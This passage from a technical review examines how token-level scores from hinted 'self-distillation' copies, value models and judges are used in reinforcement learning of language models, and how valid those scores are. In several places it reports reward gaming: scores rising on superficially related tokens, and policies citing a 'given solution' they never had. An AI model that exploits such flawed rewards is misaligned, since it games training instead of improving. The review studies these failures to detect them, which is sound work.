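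Hübotter and colleagues also averaged SDPO's scores over each rollout, giving every token the same score. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than scoring each token separately. Some of SDPO's advantage therefore comes from the feedback and some from scoring tokens separately. The advantage over GRPO was larger for larger models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family.

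On four science subjects and a tool-use test, the only hints were the policy's own successful rollouts. The paper reports averages over two models of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO, but its individual scores average 70.0% and 66.8%. Chemistry accounts for about nine-tenths of that difference between the methods. In the other eight comparisons, SDPO leads by an average of only 0.4 points, and it scores lower than GRPO in biology with both models. However, SDPO's answers were shorter than GRPO's by a factor of more than three on average.

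### Removing credit that any problem would earn

Shen and colleagues looked at SDPO's scores on a programming problem and found that "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" earned about as much as the choice of algorithm. Such text fits the feedback, but it would fit the feedback for many other problems too. Their method, CREDIT, therefore scores the same rollout with the same feedback a second time, after swapping in an unrelated problem $x'$, and subtracts a fraction of the result:

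$$R_t=r_t-\lambda\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x',z,y_{<t}).$$

The logarithm is negative, so the correction gives a bonus to tokens that would be unlikely in an answer to another problem. With the recommended $\lambda$ of 0.1, a generic token with a probability of 90% under the other problem gains 0.01, and a problem-specific token with a probability of 1% gains 0.46. Larger values of $\lambda$ lowered accuracy.

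| Training | Qwen3-8B, average % | OLMo-3-7B, average % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 30.4 |
| GRPO | 58.4 | 54.6 |
| SDPO | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| CREDIT | 67.0 | 68.2 |

These are the same five science and tool-use tests. The correction adds only about 1% to the time per step, but the evidence for it is modest. More than half of the 4.4-point gain on OLMo comes from biology, where the margin of error on each score is over 11 points.

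The table also provides an independent comparison of SDPO with GRPO, in which SDPO leads by 7.6 and 9.2 points. Much of that lead may come from a weak baseline, because GRPO did far worse here than in the original experiments. Its biology score with Qwen3-8B was 29.4%, compared with 59.9% for Hübotter and colleagues.

### The score as a weight on a checked outcome

A policy trained to match the scoring copy has no protection when the hint misleads. Other methods still base the main reward on a check of the final answer, and use the copy's scores only to divide that reward among the tokens.

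OPPO starts from the share of rollouts in the group that succeeded, adjusted slightly to avoid 0 and 1, and converts it to log-odds. It then adds each token's score in turn, and the token's raw advantage is the resulting change in the estimated chance of success. For small scores this is approximately

$$A_t\approx V(1-V)\,r_t.$$

The factor $V(1-V)$ is largest when the outcome is most uncertain. A score of −1 lowers an estimate of 0.5 by 0.23, but an estimate of 0.02 by only 0.01. The penalties on the copied 8 and the 16 in the baker's wrong solution would therefore shrink if the estimate had already fallen close to zero at the first 8. GAE with a good value model would also shrink them.

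OPPO then keeps only the size of each advantage and takes the sign from the outcome, so that every token in a right rollout counts as good and every token in a wrong one as bad. RLMEC's clipping ranges similarly let the final answer decide the sign. In OPPO, this has an odd consequence. In "12 - 5 = 7. 7 + 8 = 16.", the correct 7 raises the estimated chance of success, and because the rollout fails, it gets a larger penalty than a neutral token. (A final normalisation across the group can also flip the sign of small advantages.)

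Even so, the step turned out to be essential. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, the 30-problem contest.

| Training | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.4 |
| SDPO | 48.2 |
| OPPO | 49.5 |
| OPPO without the running estimate | 46.8 |
| OPPO with signs from the scores | 43.0 |

When the signs came from the scores, reward rose fastest at first but declined after about 150 steps, as scores became extreme on tokens that were only superficially related to the answer. Across all seven tests, OPPO beat GRPO by an average of 2.7 points, both for this model and for Phi-4-mini. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the scorer, the leads grew to 3.8 and 4.1 points, though part of that increase may be distillation from a stronger model.

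*VASPO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the reference solution to both PPO's value model and the scoring copy. The value model still predicts how often the policy will succeed without help, but it can now compare an unfinished rollout with the solution. The scoring copy has a minor role, which is to adjust some of the positive advantages. VASPO multiplies these by the ratio of the token's probability with the solution to its probability without it, limiting the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, and leaves negative advantages unchanged.

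On six mathematics tests, VASPO raised the average from PPO's 50.6% to 53.2% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 31.6% to 33.4% for OLMo3-7B. The ablation covers four of the tests and a set of logic puzzles:

| Training of the Qwen model | Mathematics, % | Logic puzzles, % |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| PPO, value model with the solution | 55.7 | 59.7 |
| VASPO | 56.3 | 60.8 |

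In mathematics, about four-fifths of the gain comes from the better-informed value model. The token weights matter more in the puzzles, but the total gain there is smaller. In these experiments, OPSD by itself lowered the Qwen model's six-test average from 49.8% to 34.8%. One reason may be that training ran longer than Zhao and colleagues recommend.

The score can also be used in a separate loss. Tan and Hong add an OPSD-style term to GRPO. It uses the shortest correct rollout in the group as the hint for the opening tokens of the longest incorrect one, and it gets the most weight when about half the group's rollouts are correct. With this method, Qwen3-8B averaged 65.6% on the three contests used in the OPSD experiments, 1.6 points above GRPO and 0.8 above OPSD. OPSD remained better overall for the smaller models, whose own solutions are probably less reliable hints. *Unifying Group-Relative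 and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) instead applies GRPO to correct rollouts and SDPO to incorrect ones.

### The score as a KL penalty

If the hinted copy replaces the reference model in a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the penalty at each token is $-\beta r_t$. Subtracting this penalty adds $\beta$ times the self-distillation score $r_t$ to the reward. Li and colleagues note that without an outcome reward, this is on-policy distillation.

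Hübotter and colleagues tested a combination with the outcome reward, although they describe it as a mixture of two advantages:

$$A_t=0.9\,A_t^{\mathrm{GRPO}}+0.1\,r_t.$$

Apart from the overall scale, this is GRPO with a KL penalty of strength 1/9 towards the hinted copy. On LiveCodeBench, it did much better than SDPO alone when the policy had 0.6 billion parameters and slightly worse when it had 8 billion. The smaller model's hinted scores are presumably less reliable.

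This kind of penalty protects less against drift than the usual one, because it pulls the policy towards a copy that has been given the hint, and that copy's behaviour may depend on the hint.

### What to give the scoring copy

Shorter and vaguer hints often work as well as a complete worked solution. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu et al., 2026) trained Qwen3 models with OPSD and changed only the hint. For the baker problem, the named strategy might be "apply the changes in order", the framing "follow a quantity through losses and gains", and the category "arithmetic word problem". The figures are averages of peak scores on the three contests, from one run each.

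| Hint | Average length, tokens | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 657 | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Named strategy | 39 | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Framing | 25 | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Problem category | 18 | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer only | – | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

The differences between hints are mostly small, but Tian and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with three random seeds. With the two larger models, the framing and the category each beat the full solution in every run when scores were averaged over all checkpoints, by a mean of 0.5 to 1.0 points. The smallest model did slightly better with the full solution. A small model may need the worked steps, while a larger one can fill them in and may do worse when tied to one method.

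A hint that gives only the problem's category, without the answer or any steps, produces nearly all of the benefit, so the content of the solution can't be the main source of OPSD's gains, at least in this set-up. The main source could be the scoring copy's thinking mode, which was the same for every hint. Two other experiments support this conclusion. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the solution to a different problem can work better than the correct one on several benchmarks. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) report in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* that it mostly doesn't matter whether a solution from a stronger model reaches the right answer, although it matters a good deal when a model imitates that solution directly.

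The worked steps were more useful in VASPO, where replacing the full solution with only the answer lowered accuracy by 1.7 points in mathematics and 1.9 points in the puzzles. In VASPO the value model also received the hint, and it probably judges the progress of an unfinished solution less well when it has only the answer.

For programming, Hübotter and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback after 60 steps of training:

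| Hint | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Test results and error messages | 39.9 |
| One of the policy's own successful rollouts | 42.6 |
| Both | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the rollout to be scored | 44.5 |

Error messages complement successful rollouts by describing what went wrong. Showing the scoring copy the original rollout as well made it more likely to repeat that rollout, and the policy then explored less. Unlike RLMEC's rewriter, the scoring copy isn't trained to correct rollouts, so it may also repeat their mistakes.

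The hint can also be a general rule. Tian and colleagues mention earlier methods that put an instruction such as "be concise" in the scoring copy's input. This may be a good way to teach a habit, but the score then measures how well each token follows the rule, so a concise wrong answer can score well.

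## Testing whether a token score measures a token's contribution

A token's contribution is its advantage, the change in the policy's expected success from choosing it. A generative model's probability measures how likely the token is under that model in that context. The two may not agree, so anyone who trains on such a score needs evidence that it reflects the token's advantage.

### When a likelihood can stand in for a contribution

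Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, give the exact condition. At a given prefix, let $Q(v)$ be the expected success if the policy chooses token $v$ and then continues as usual, and let $d(v)$ be the token's score. Training moves probability from some tokens to others. The score values every such move in proportion to its real effect on success only if

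$$d(v)=\omega_0+\omega_1\,Q(v),\qquad \omega_1>0,$$

with the same $\omega_0$ and $\omega_1$ for every token at that prefix. The offset $\omega_0$ is harmless because any probability that one token gains, others lose.

A token score must do more than rank the tokens correctly. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, three tokens have values of 0, 1 and 2 and scores of 0, 1 and 4. Moving two percentage points of probability from the middle token, one to each of the others, leaves the expected value unchanged, because the gain from the best token cancels the loss from the middle one. But the expected score rises by 0.02, so training on the score would make this change even though it doesn't improve the expected value.

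Even the ideal log-ratio from Bayes' rule, which compares a token's probability among successes with its probability among failures, fails this test when there are more than two options, because it measures log-odds. If three tokens lead to success 50%, 90% and 99% of the time, their log-odds are 0, 2.2 and 4.6. The score therefore rises slightly more from 90% to 99% than from 50% to 90%, though the gain in success rate is less than a quarter as large. This is a mild fault, because the best token still scores highest. The difference between a hint and knowledge of success is a bigger concern.

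The easiest check is to average a score over each rollout and compute its AUC, the chance that a random correct rollout scores above a random incorrect one. True advantages would have an AUC of 1, because they add up to the outcome minus the prompt's value, which is positive for every correct rollout and negative for every incorrect one unless the prompt's value is exactly 0 or 1. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a score that fails this check can't be ranking individual tokens correctly. This claim is slightly too strong, because $\omega_1$ may differ between prefixes. A score could rank the possible tokens correctly after every prefix and still fail the check if it exaggerated the good tokens in rollouts that end up incorrect. But this would bring the AUC down to chance only by an unlikely coincidence.

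Passing proves much less, because a score that gave every token of a right answer +1 and every token of a wrong answer −1 would have an AUC of 1 despite containing no token-level information.

### A score at chance level

The main experiment trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on mathematics problems and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. For each rollout, another language model read the problem, the reference solution, the checked outcome and the whole rollout. It then wrote two pieces of feedback, one helpful and one plausible but wrong. A token's score was its log-probability with the helpful feedback in the input minus its log-probability with the wrong feedback.

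The AUC was 0.505, with a 95% interval from 0.483 to 0.524. After adjustment for response length it was 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

A simpler score, which compares the helpful feedback with no feedback, averaged −0.033 per token on correct rollouts and −0.050 on incorrect ones. Nguyen and colleagues take the negative average on correct rollouts as evidence that the signal points in the wrong direction. That criticism seems unfair, because for any fixed hint, the average of such a log-ratio over the policy's own rollouts is minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. The important measure is the gap between correct and incorrect rollouts, which has the right sign but is only 0.017.

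Five training runs then added the two-sided score to the outcome's advantage in different ways. Accuracy is the average over four attempts at each problem.

| Training | AIME 2025, % |
|---|---|
| GRPO, outcomes only | 64.2 |
| Score added, with less weight on near-certain tokens | 33.9 |
| Score added, after clipping extreme log-ratios | 27.5 |
| Score added, with both adjustments | 30.0 |
| Score added, with a full KL correction | 24.2 |
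| Score added, with a partial KL correction | 25.0 |

The first three of these versions limited each token's addition to between −0.5 and +0.5 and never let it reverse the sign set by the outcome, but these limits evidently gave little protection. A short calculation in the paper shows why preserving the sign guarantees so little. Suppose two tokens influence the reward equally, and the outcome-only update pushes each by 1/8. Weights of 1.9 and 0.1 are both positive and average 1, but they change the pushes to about 0.24 and 0.01, so the policy would learn almost nothing about the second token. The same caution applies to OPPO and VASPO, which use a hinted copy's scores to adjust the size of the outcome's advantages.

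The length limit does not explain why the weaker policies did worse, since at most 4.2% of their answers reached it, compared with 23.3% for outcome-only training. Outcome-only training may have taught the policy to reason at greater length, and the token scores may have prevented this.

These runs are good evidence against this score and weaker evidence against hinted scores in general. The choice of problems can't explain the gaps, since even the most favourable interval ends 17.9 points below GRPO. But each configuration was run only once, and all five comparisons share a single outcome-only run, so variation between training runs remains unmeasured. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the helpful feedback hides some numbers and often includes formatting advice, while the wrong feedback states its numbers outright, so the score partly measures a reaction to two writing styles.

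### Where the weight falls

In a separate run without these safeguards, between 57% and 71% of the total absolute weight fell on the 10% of tokens where the policy was most uncertain. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports a similar concentration in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, where 3% of tokens accounted for 52% of the total absolute score.

True advantages would also be concentrated on a few tokens, because a token that the policy was certain to write can't change the policy's chance of success. Concentrated scores are therefore not a fault in themselves, but they mean that a few scores have most of the influence on training. An average over all tokens can look reasonable while those few are wrong.

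Processing the scores can also change their signs. Nguyen and colleagues subtract the policy's expected score at each prefix. This makes no difference on average if the feedback is fixed beforehand, but it can turn a token's penalty into a reward. For example, if the expected score is −0.2, a token scored −0.1 ends up at +0.1. A check on the raw scores may therefore miss the values used to train the policy.

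### Feedback that describes its own rollout

A rollout may also score well just for matching its own description if the feedback was written after reading the rollout. In the extreme case, a policy outputs 0 or 1, the feedback repeats that output, and the score rewards agreement between them, so every answer gets the maximum score.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore scored rollouts with feedback written about a different rollout for the same problem. Scores based on each rollout's own feedback had an AUC of 0.588. Feedback from other rollouts gave 0.512 in one form and 0.416 in a second form that contrasted correct and incorrect intermediate facts. But the 0.416 rose to 0.587 when they compared rollouts only within the same problem.

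Such a reversal is possible because a pooled AUC compares answers across problems. If scores are lower on easy problems, right answers will tend to have low scores overall, even if they score higher than wrong answers within each problem. GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt, so the within-problem figure is the relevant one, and at 0.587 it is at least above chance. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no version had a stable relationship with correctness. That seems right, though the forms of feedback differed in wording as well as in source, so the drop from 0.588 to 0.512 can't be attributed to the change of rollout.

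A score can be independent and still be invalid. If 90% of a policy's rollouts reach the same wrong answer, feedback that repeats another rollout's answer will usually favour that wrong answer.

### A score that passed

The same check gave a very different result for Qwen3-8B trained with SDPO on biology questions. The hint was one sentence stating the correct answer.

| Qwen3-8B | AUC | AUC within a problem | Accuracy before training, % | Accuracy after, % |
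|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without long reasoning | 0.924 | 0.833 | 31.50 | 58.25 |
| With long reasoning | 0.813 | 0.709 | 26.25 | 54.25 |

Nguyen and colleagues cite this contrast between two systems to support using AUC as a practical screen. AUC is a sensible screen, but the systems differ in model, subject, hint and training loss, so any of these could explain why one succeeded.

The biology result is also weaker support for token-level credit than it looks. When the hint contains the answer, the tokens that state a rollout's final answer become much more or much less likely. These tokens alone could separate right rollouts from wrong ones, even if the scores on the reasoning before them were noise. Nguyen and colleagues report no outcome-only run on biology either, and in Hübotter and colleagues' original experiments, SDPO did worse than GRPO on that subject with both models.

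### The information is there, but scoring misses it

On the mathematics problems, an outside judge with the same inputs picked the better of two solutions in 51 of 54 pairs (94%). With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 98%, but even the low end is far above chance. The inputs therefore contained enough information to tell good solutions from bad ones. Because the judge was a different model, this result doesn't show whether gpt-oss-20b could have used that information.

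Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, come closer to separating the two. A grading model quoted the incorrect sentences in failed solutions to logic puzzles and competition problems, and an error counted only if two other models accepted it. They then compared the scores just after a rollout's first error with those in error-free stretches of the same rollout, and subtracted the effect of an irrelevant hint from another problem.

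A useful hint should change the scoring copy's predictions more at the error than elsewhere (a positive reaction). It should also make the policy's tokens less likely at the error (a negative shift). The figures are for Qwen3-1.7B, measured in standard deviations of the clean stretches.

| Hint | Logic puzzles: reaction | Logic puzzles: shift | Hardest mathematics: reaction | Hardest mathematics: shift |
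|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 | +0.78 | −0.54 |
| Critique by the model itself | +0.16 | −0.07 | +0.18 | −0.07 |

With the reference solution as the hint, the scores barely changed at errors, and if anything they were higher for the wrong tokens. They also couldn't distinguish correct rollouts from incorrect ones for the same problem. Using a larger scoring model, Qwen3-8B, didn't help.

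Maniparambil and colleagues explain this by the lack of a search for the mistake. Finding a mistake requires comparing the attempt with the solution, which a model has to do when it writes a critique but not when it only predicts the next token at each position. Because the critic received the same reference solution, they argue that the critique adds no information and only puts what was already there into a form that the scoring copy can use.

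That is doubtful for GPT-5.2, a much stronger model that adds its own reasoning. GPT-5.2 was also one of the two models that decided which errors counted, which favours its critiques. The model's own critique is the fairer comparison, but it had little effect for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which quoted a passage within five sentences of a real error in only about a fifth of failed rollouts. GPT-5.2 did so in roughly three-fifths. With a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, self-written critiques produced a reaction of 0.40 to 0.54, compared with 0.09 to 0.21 for the reference solution. So the explanation looks right for models that can find the errors.

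The implications for RLMEC are unclear because nobody has tested a rewriter in this way. RLMEC's rewriter also scores in a single pass, but it was trained to correct wrong solutions and may have learned to do the comparison inside the network.

### Training can succeed for other reasons

The results with vague hints and unchecked solutions cast doubt on the argument that, because OPSD often improves a policy, its scores must have some value. Experiments with stricter controls weaken this argument further.

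Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, replaced the reference solution with a worked solution to a different problem. The prompt told the scoring copy that this was neither a solution nor a hint. Average accuracy on three contests rose from 18.7% to 26.1% for Qwen3-4B, against 23.1% with the proper solution. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 20.4%, 41.4% and 31.1%. They then tried other contexts with the 4-billion-parameter model:

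| What the scoring copy sees besides the problem | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| (No training) | 18.7 |
| Nothing | 0.8 |
| The correct final answer | 15.3 |
| The same algebra solution every time | 28.5 |
| That algebra solution with an error in it | 29.6 |
| A worked "1 + 1" | 4.3 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |

A fixed, incorrect solution to an unrelated problem can't show where a rollout goes wrong. Whatever the policy learned from it was presumably a way of writing or reasoning that the example brought out. Each condition had only one training run, so the small differences mean little, but the pattern is clear enough.

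The collapse with no hint is strange because the scoring copy and the policy in this test start with the same parameters and work in the same mode, so with identical prompts there should be nothing to learn. OPSD's cap on each vocabulary entry's share of the loss may be responsible. Suppose the scoring copy gives two tokens 50% each and the policy drifts to 30% and 70%. The two terms of the KL divergence are +0.26 and −0.17, so the drift raises the loss by 0.09. With a cap of 0.05 on each term, the total becomes −0.12, so the drift lowers the loss instead. If this is what happened, some contexts may have looked helpful partly because they kept training stable.

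Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) included a control without a hint in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* This control did not collapse, because the scoring copy reasoned at length while the policy answered directly. They also wrote six hints for each problem, ranging from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's gains, in percentage points, on held-out problems of the same kind after 100 training steps and on three contests after 50.

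| Hint | Same kind of problem | Contests |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.8 | +4.1 |
| Another problem's answer | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| Correct answer | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| Polished solution | +3.1 | +4.9 |
| Full reasoning trace | +2.4 | +2.3 |

With no hint, the model still achieved more than half of the best gain on similar problems and most of the best gain on the contests. Only the polished solution was detectably better than no hint, by 1.3 points, and that difference was not significant after correcting for the six hints tested. In a second model family, SmolLM3, however, the full trace added 2 points after 50 steps.

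Zhang and colleagues also found that whether a score is valid depends on the rollouts it is applied to. With the full trace as the hint, correct rollouts scored higher than incorrect ones when the policy answered directly, but lower when it reasoned at length. Training on the long rollouts, with the same problems and hints, turned the gains into losses in both model families.

Harne, Karkar and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion in *Privileged, but biased*. As Nguyen and colleagues summarize it, the scoring copy's scores reflected how closely a rollout followed the reference solution more than whether it was correct. Much of the training signal fell on stopwords and punctuation, and the loss per token was indistinguishable between correct and incorrect rollouts.

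How well the model solves problems with a hint is not a valid measure of the hint either. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a small example. A policy must write a string of identical bits, all 0s or all 1s, and starts by choosing each bit at random. The scoring copy sees the last bit of the policy's rollout and always predicts that bit, so by itself it would succeed every time. But the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and nothing earlier in the rollout reveals which. Averaged over rollouts, the scoring copy therefore gives each bit a 50% probability at every position, which is what the policy does already, so the policy learns nothing. In practice, a policy may also learn the wrong behavior. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* describes trained policies that referred to "the given solution" when they had only been given a question.

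### Estimating the contribution directly

The most direct way to measure a token's contribution is to have the policy complete the answer many times from just before the token and from just after it, then compare the success rates. *VinePPO* (2024) replaces PPO's value model with such estimates, made between reasoning steps. This method needs no hint or theory about likelihoods because it directly estimates the change in success probability that defines the contribution.

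Success rates estimated from sampled continuations are noisy. With 8 continuations from each point and a success rate near 50%, the difference between two points has a standard error of 0.25. That is small enough to detect an error that drops the success rate from 80% to zero, but a step that adds 5 percentage points would need about 800 continuations from each point to reach two standard errors. Even 8 continuations at each of 100 steps means generating 800 extra answers for one rollout, each about half the full length on average. Doing this for every token of a 20,000-token solution would be impractical.

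An accurate trained model can make such estimates with far less computation. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* trains one by adding two penalties to an ordinary preference loss: the squared difference between each prefix's score and the final score, and the squared difference between the scores at neighbouring tokens. The mean minimizes an average squared difference, so both penalties push each prefix's score towards the expected final score. A token's contribution is then the change in score when that token is added. For a list of Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of an 8, the score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers over the correct numbers that follow.

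The table shows how often the model preferred the better of two responses after reading only half of each.

| Model | Ordinary reward model, % | Log-ratio model, % | With the two penalties, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 48.0 | 73.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 52.0 | 77.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 60.1 | 78.3 | 88.9 |

The log-ratio model is better at small sizes but ranks complete responses less accurately at every size. On the harder task of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, an 8-billion-parameter version trained only on outcomes had an average F1 score of 44.9%, compared with 78.3% for a much larger model trained on labelled steps.

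The main benefit of using one frozen model as both reward model and value model in PPO was that it cut peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19%. A related version added a small trainable adapter, but its policy was no better than one from standard PPO. A judge preferred its responses in 33.7% of comparisons and the standard policy's in 34.3%. The reward model also predicts what usually follows a prefix in its training data, but the policy may continue differently.

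*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows the value model how the policy behaves by giving it other rollouts for the same problem, each marked right or wrong. The share of right ones gives the value of the prompt, and the model can estimate the value of an unfinished rollout by comparing it with the others. Knowing the correct answer helps less, because it defines success without indicating what this policy will do next.

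A value model's input must leave out the rollout being scored. If the input includes the rollout's outcome, the model can output that outcome as its estimate at every token, which makes all the advantages zero. When Manvi and colleagues trained a model this way, its training loss and the correlation between its estimates and those of the properly trained model both fell to zero.

They then tested accuracy against the direct method, with 8 continuations from each of 9 points in 16 rollouts.

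| Value model | Error in the first third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without other rollouts | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| With other rollouts | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

If these figures are squared errors, as described, a model that always guessed 50% could never do worse than 0.25, so the ordinary value model was worse than a constant guess in the middle of a rollout. Up to 0.03 of every figure is noise from having only 8 continuations.

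The training results fit this, most clearly with $\lambda=0$, where GAE relies entirely on the value model. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the average covers four mathematics tests.

| Training on 1,024 rollouts | AIME 2025, % | Average, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 52.1 |
| GRPO | 19.0 | 60.4 |
| OPSD | 20.0 | 58.1 |
| PPO, ordinary value model, λ = 0.99 | 17.3 | 58.8 |
| PPO, ordinary value model, λ = 0 | 11.5 | 52.8 |
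| PPO, value model with other rollouts, λ = 0.99 | 16.6 | 59.3 |
| PPO, value model with other rollouts, λ = 0 | 29.3 | 67.8 |

This is some of the strongest evidence that accurate token-level credit is useful. The two value models learned from the same stored data, but training with $\lambda=0$ worked only with the one that could use other rollouts. The lead over GRPO comes from a less fair comparison, because the value model had already learned from 32 rollouts for each of many thousands of problems, and GRPO had not.

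It also takes a lot of compute. With 31 other answers of 1,000 tokens each in the input, the value model processes about 31,000 tokens before it scores anything, and with answers of 20,000 tokens it would process 620,000. Manvi and colleagues tested one small model, on mathematics only, with a value model that stayed fixed during a short training run.

### Checking a score before training on it

Together, these experiments suggest a procedure that would work for any token score, whether it comes from a rewriter, a judge, a log-ratio or a hinted copy.

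1. Collect several rollouts per problem from the policy that will be trained, in the same reasoning mode and at the same length as in training. Keep the problems with both right and wrong rollouts.
2. Average the scores over each rollout and compute the AUC within each problem. Check that length doesn't explain the result, and repeat the test with an irrelevant hint. If the hint states the answer, leave out the tokens that announce the final answer.
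3. Label the first error in a few hundred wrong rollouts, and compare the scores there with those in clean passages. The overall size of the scores is not a substitute. Tian and colleagues found that the initial divergence between the scoring copy and the policy did not predict which hint would train best. In *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), which covers 16 kinds of hint, choosing hints by the contrast at error steps did beat choosing at random.
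4. Pick about a hundred tokens with large positive or negative scores, and sample 64 continuations before and after each. This takes 12,800 partial rollouts. It is too noisy to judge a single small contribution, but it will reveal whether high scores go with real gains on average.
5. Replace the reference solution with another valid one, and measure how much the scores for the same rollout change. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) defines such a measure, which is zero if the choice of reference makes no difference.
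6. Repeat the second and third steps on the numbers that enter the update, after all clipping, centring and normalization, and look at which tokens carry most of the weight.
7. Run a short training comparison against outcomes alone, against the same scores shuffled among the tokens of each rollout, and against an irrelevant hint. Use more than one random seed, and recompute the AUC as the policy changes.

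Chen and colleagues reported little of this testing for RLMEC. Their ablation partly covers the last step, but it includes no shuffled scores or repeat runs. The scores they printed for a few selected solutions are an informal version of the third step. Their checks on the rewriter's written corrections don't test the probabilities that become rewards. They did not report an AUC for the token rewards, a systematic comparison at labelled errors or a test against sampled continuations. All three would take fairly little compute with solutions as short as RLMEC's and models of 7 billion parameters.
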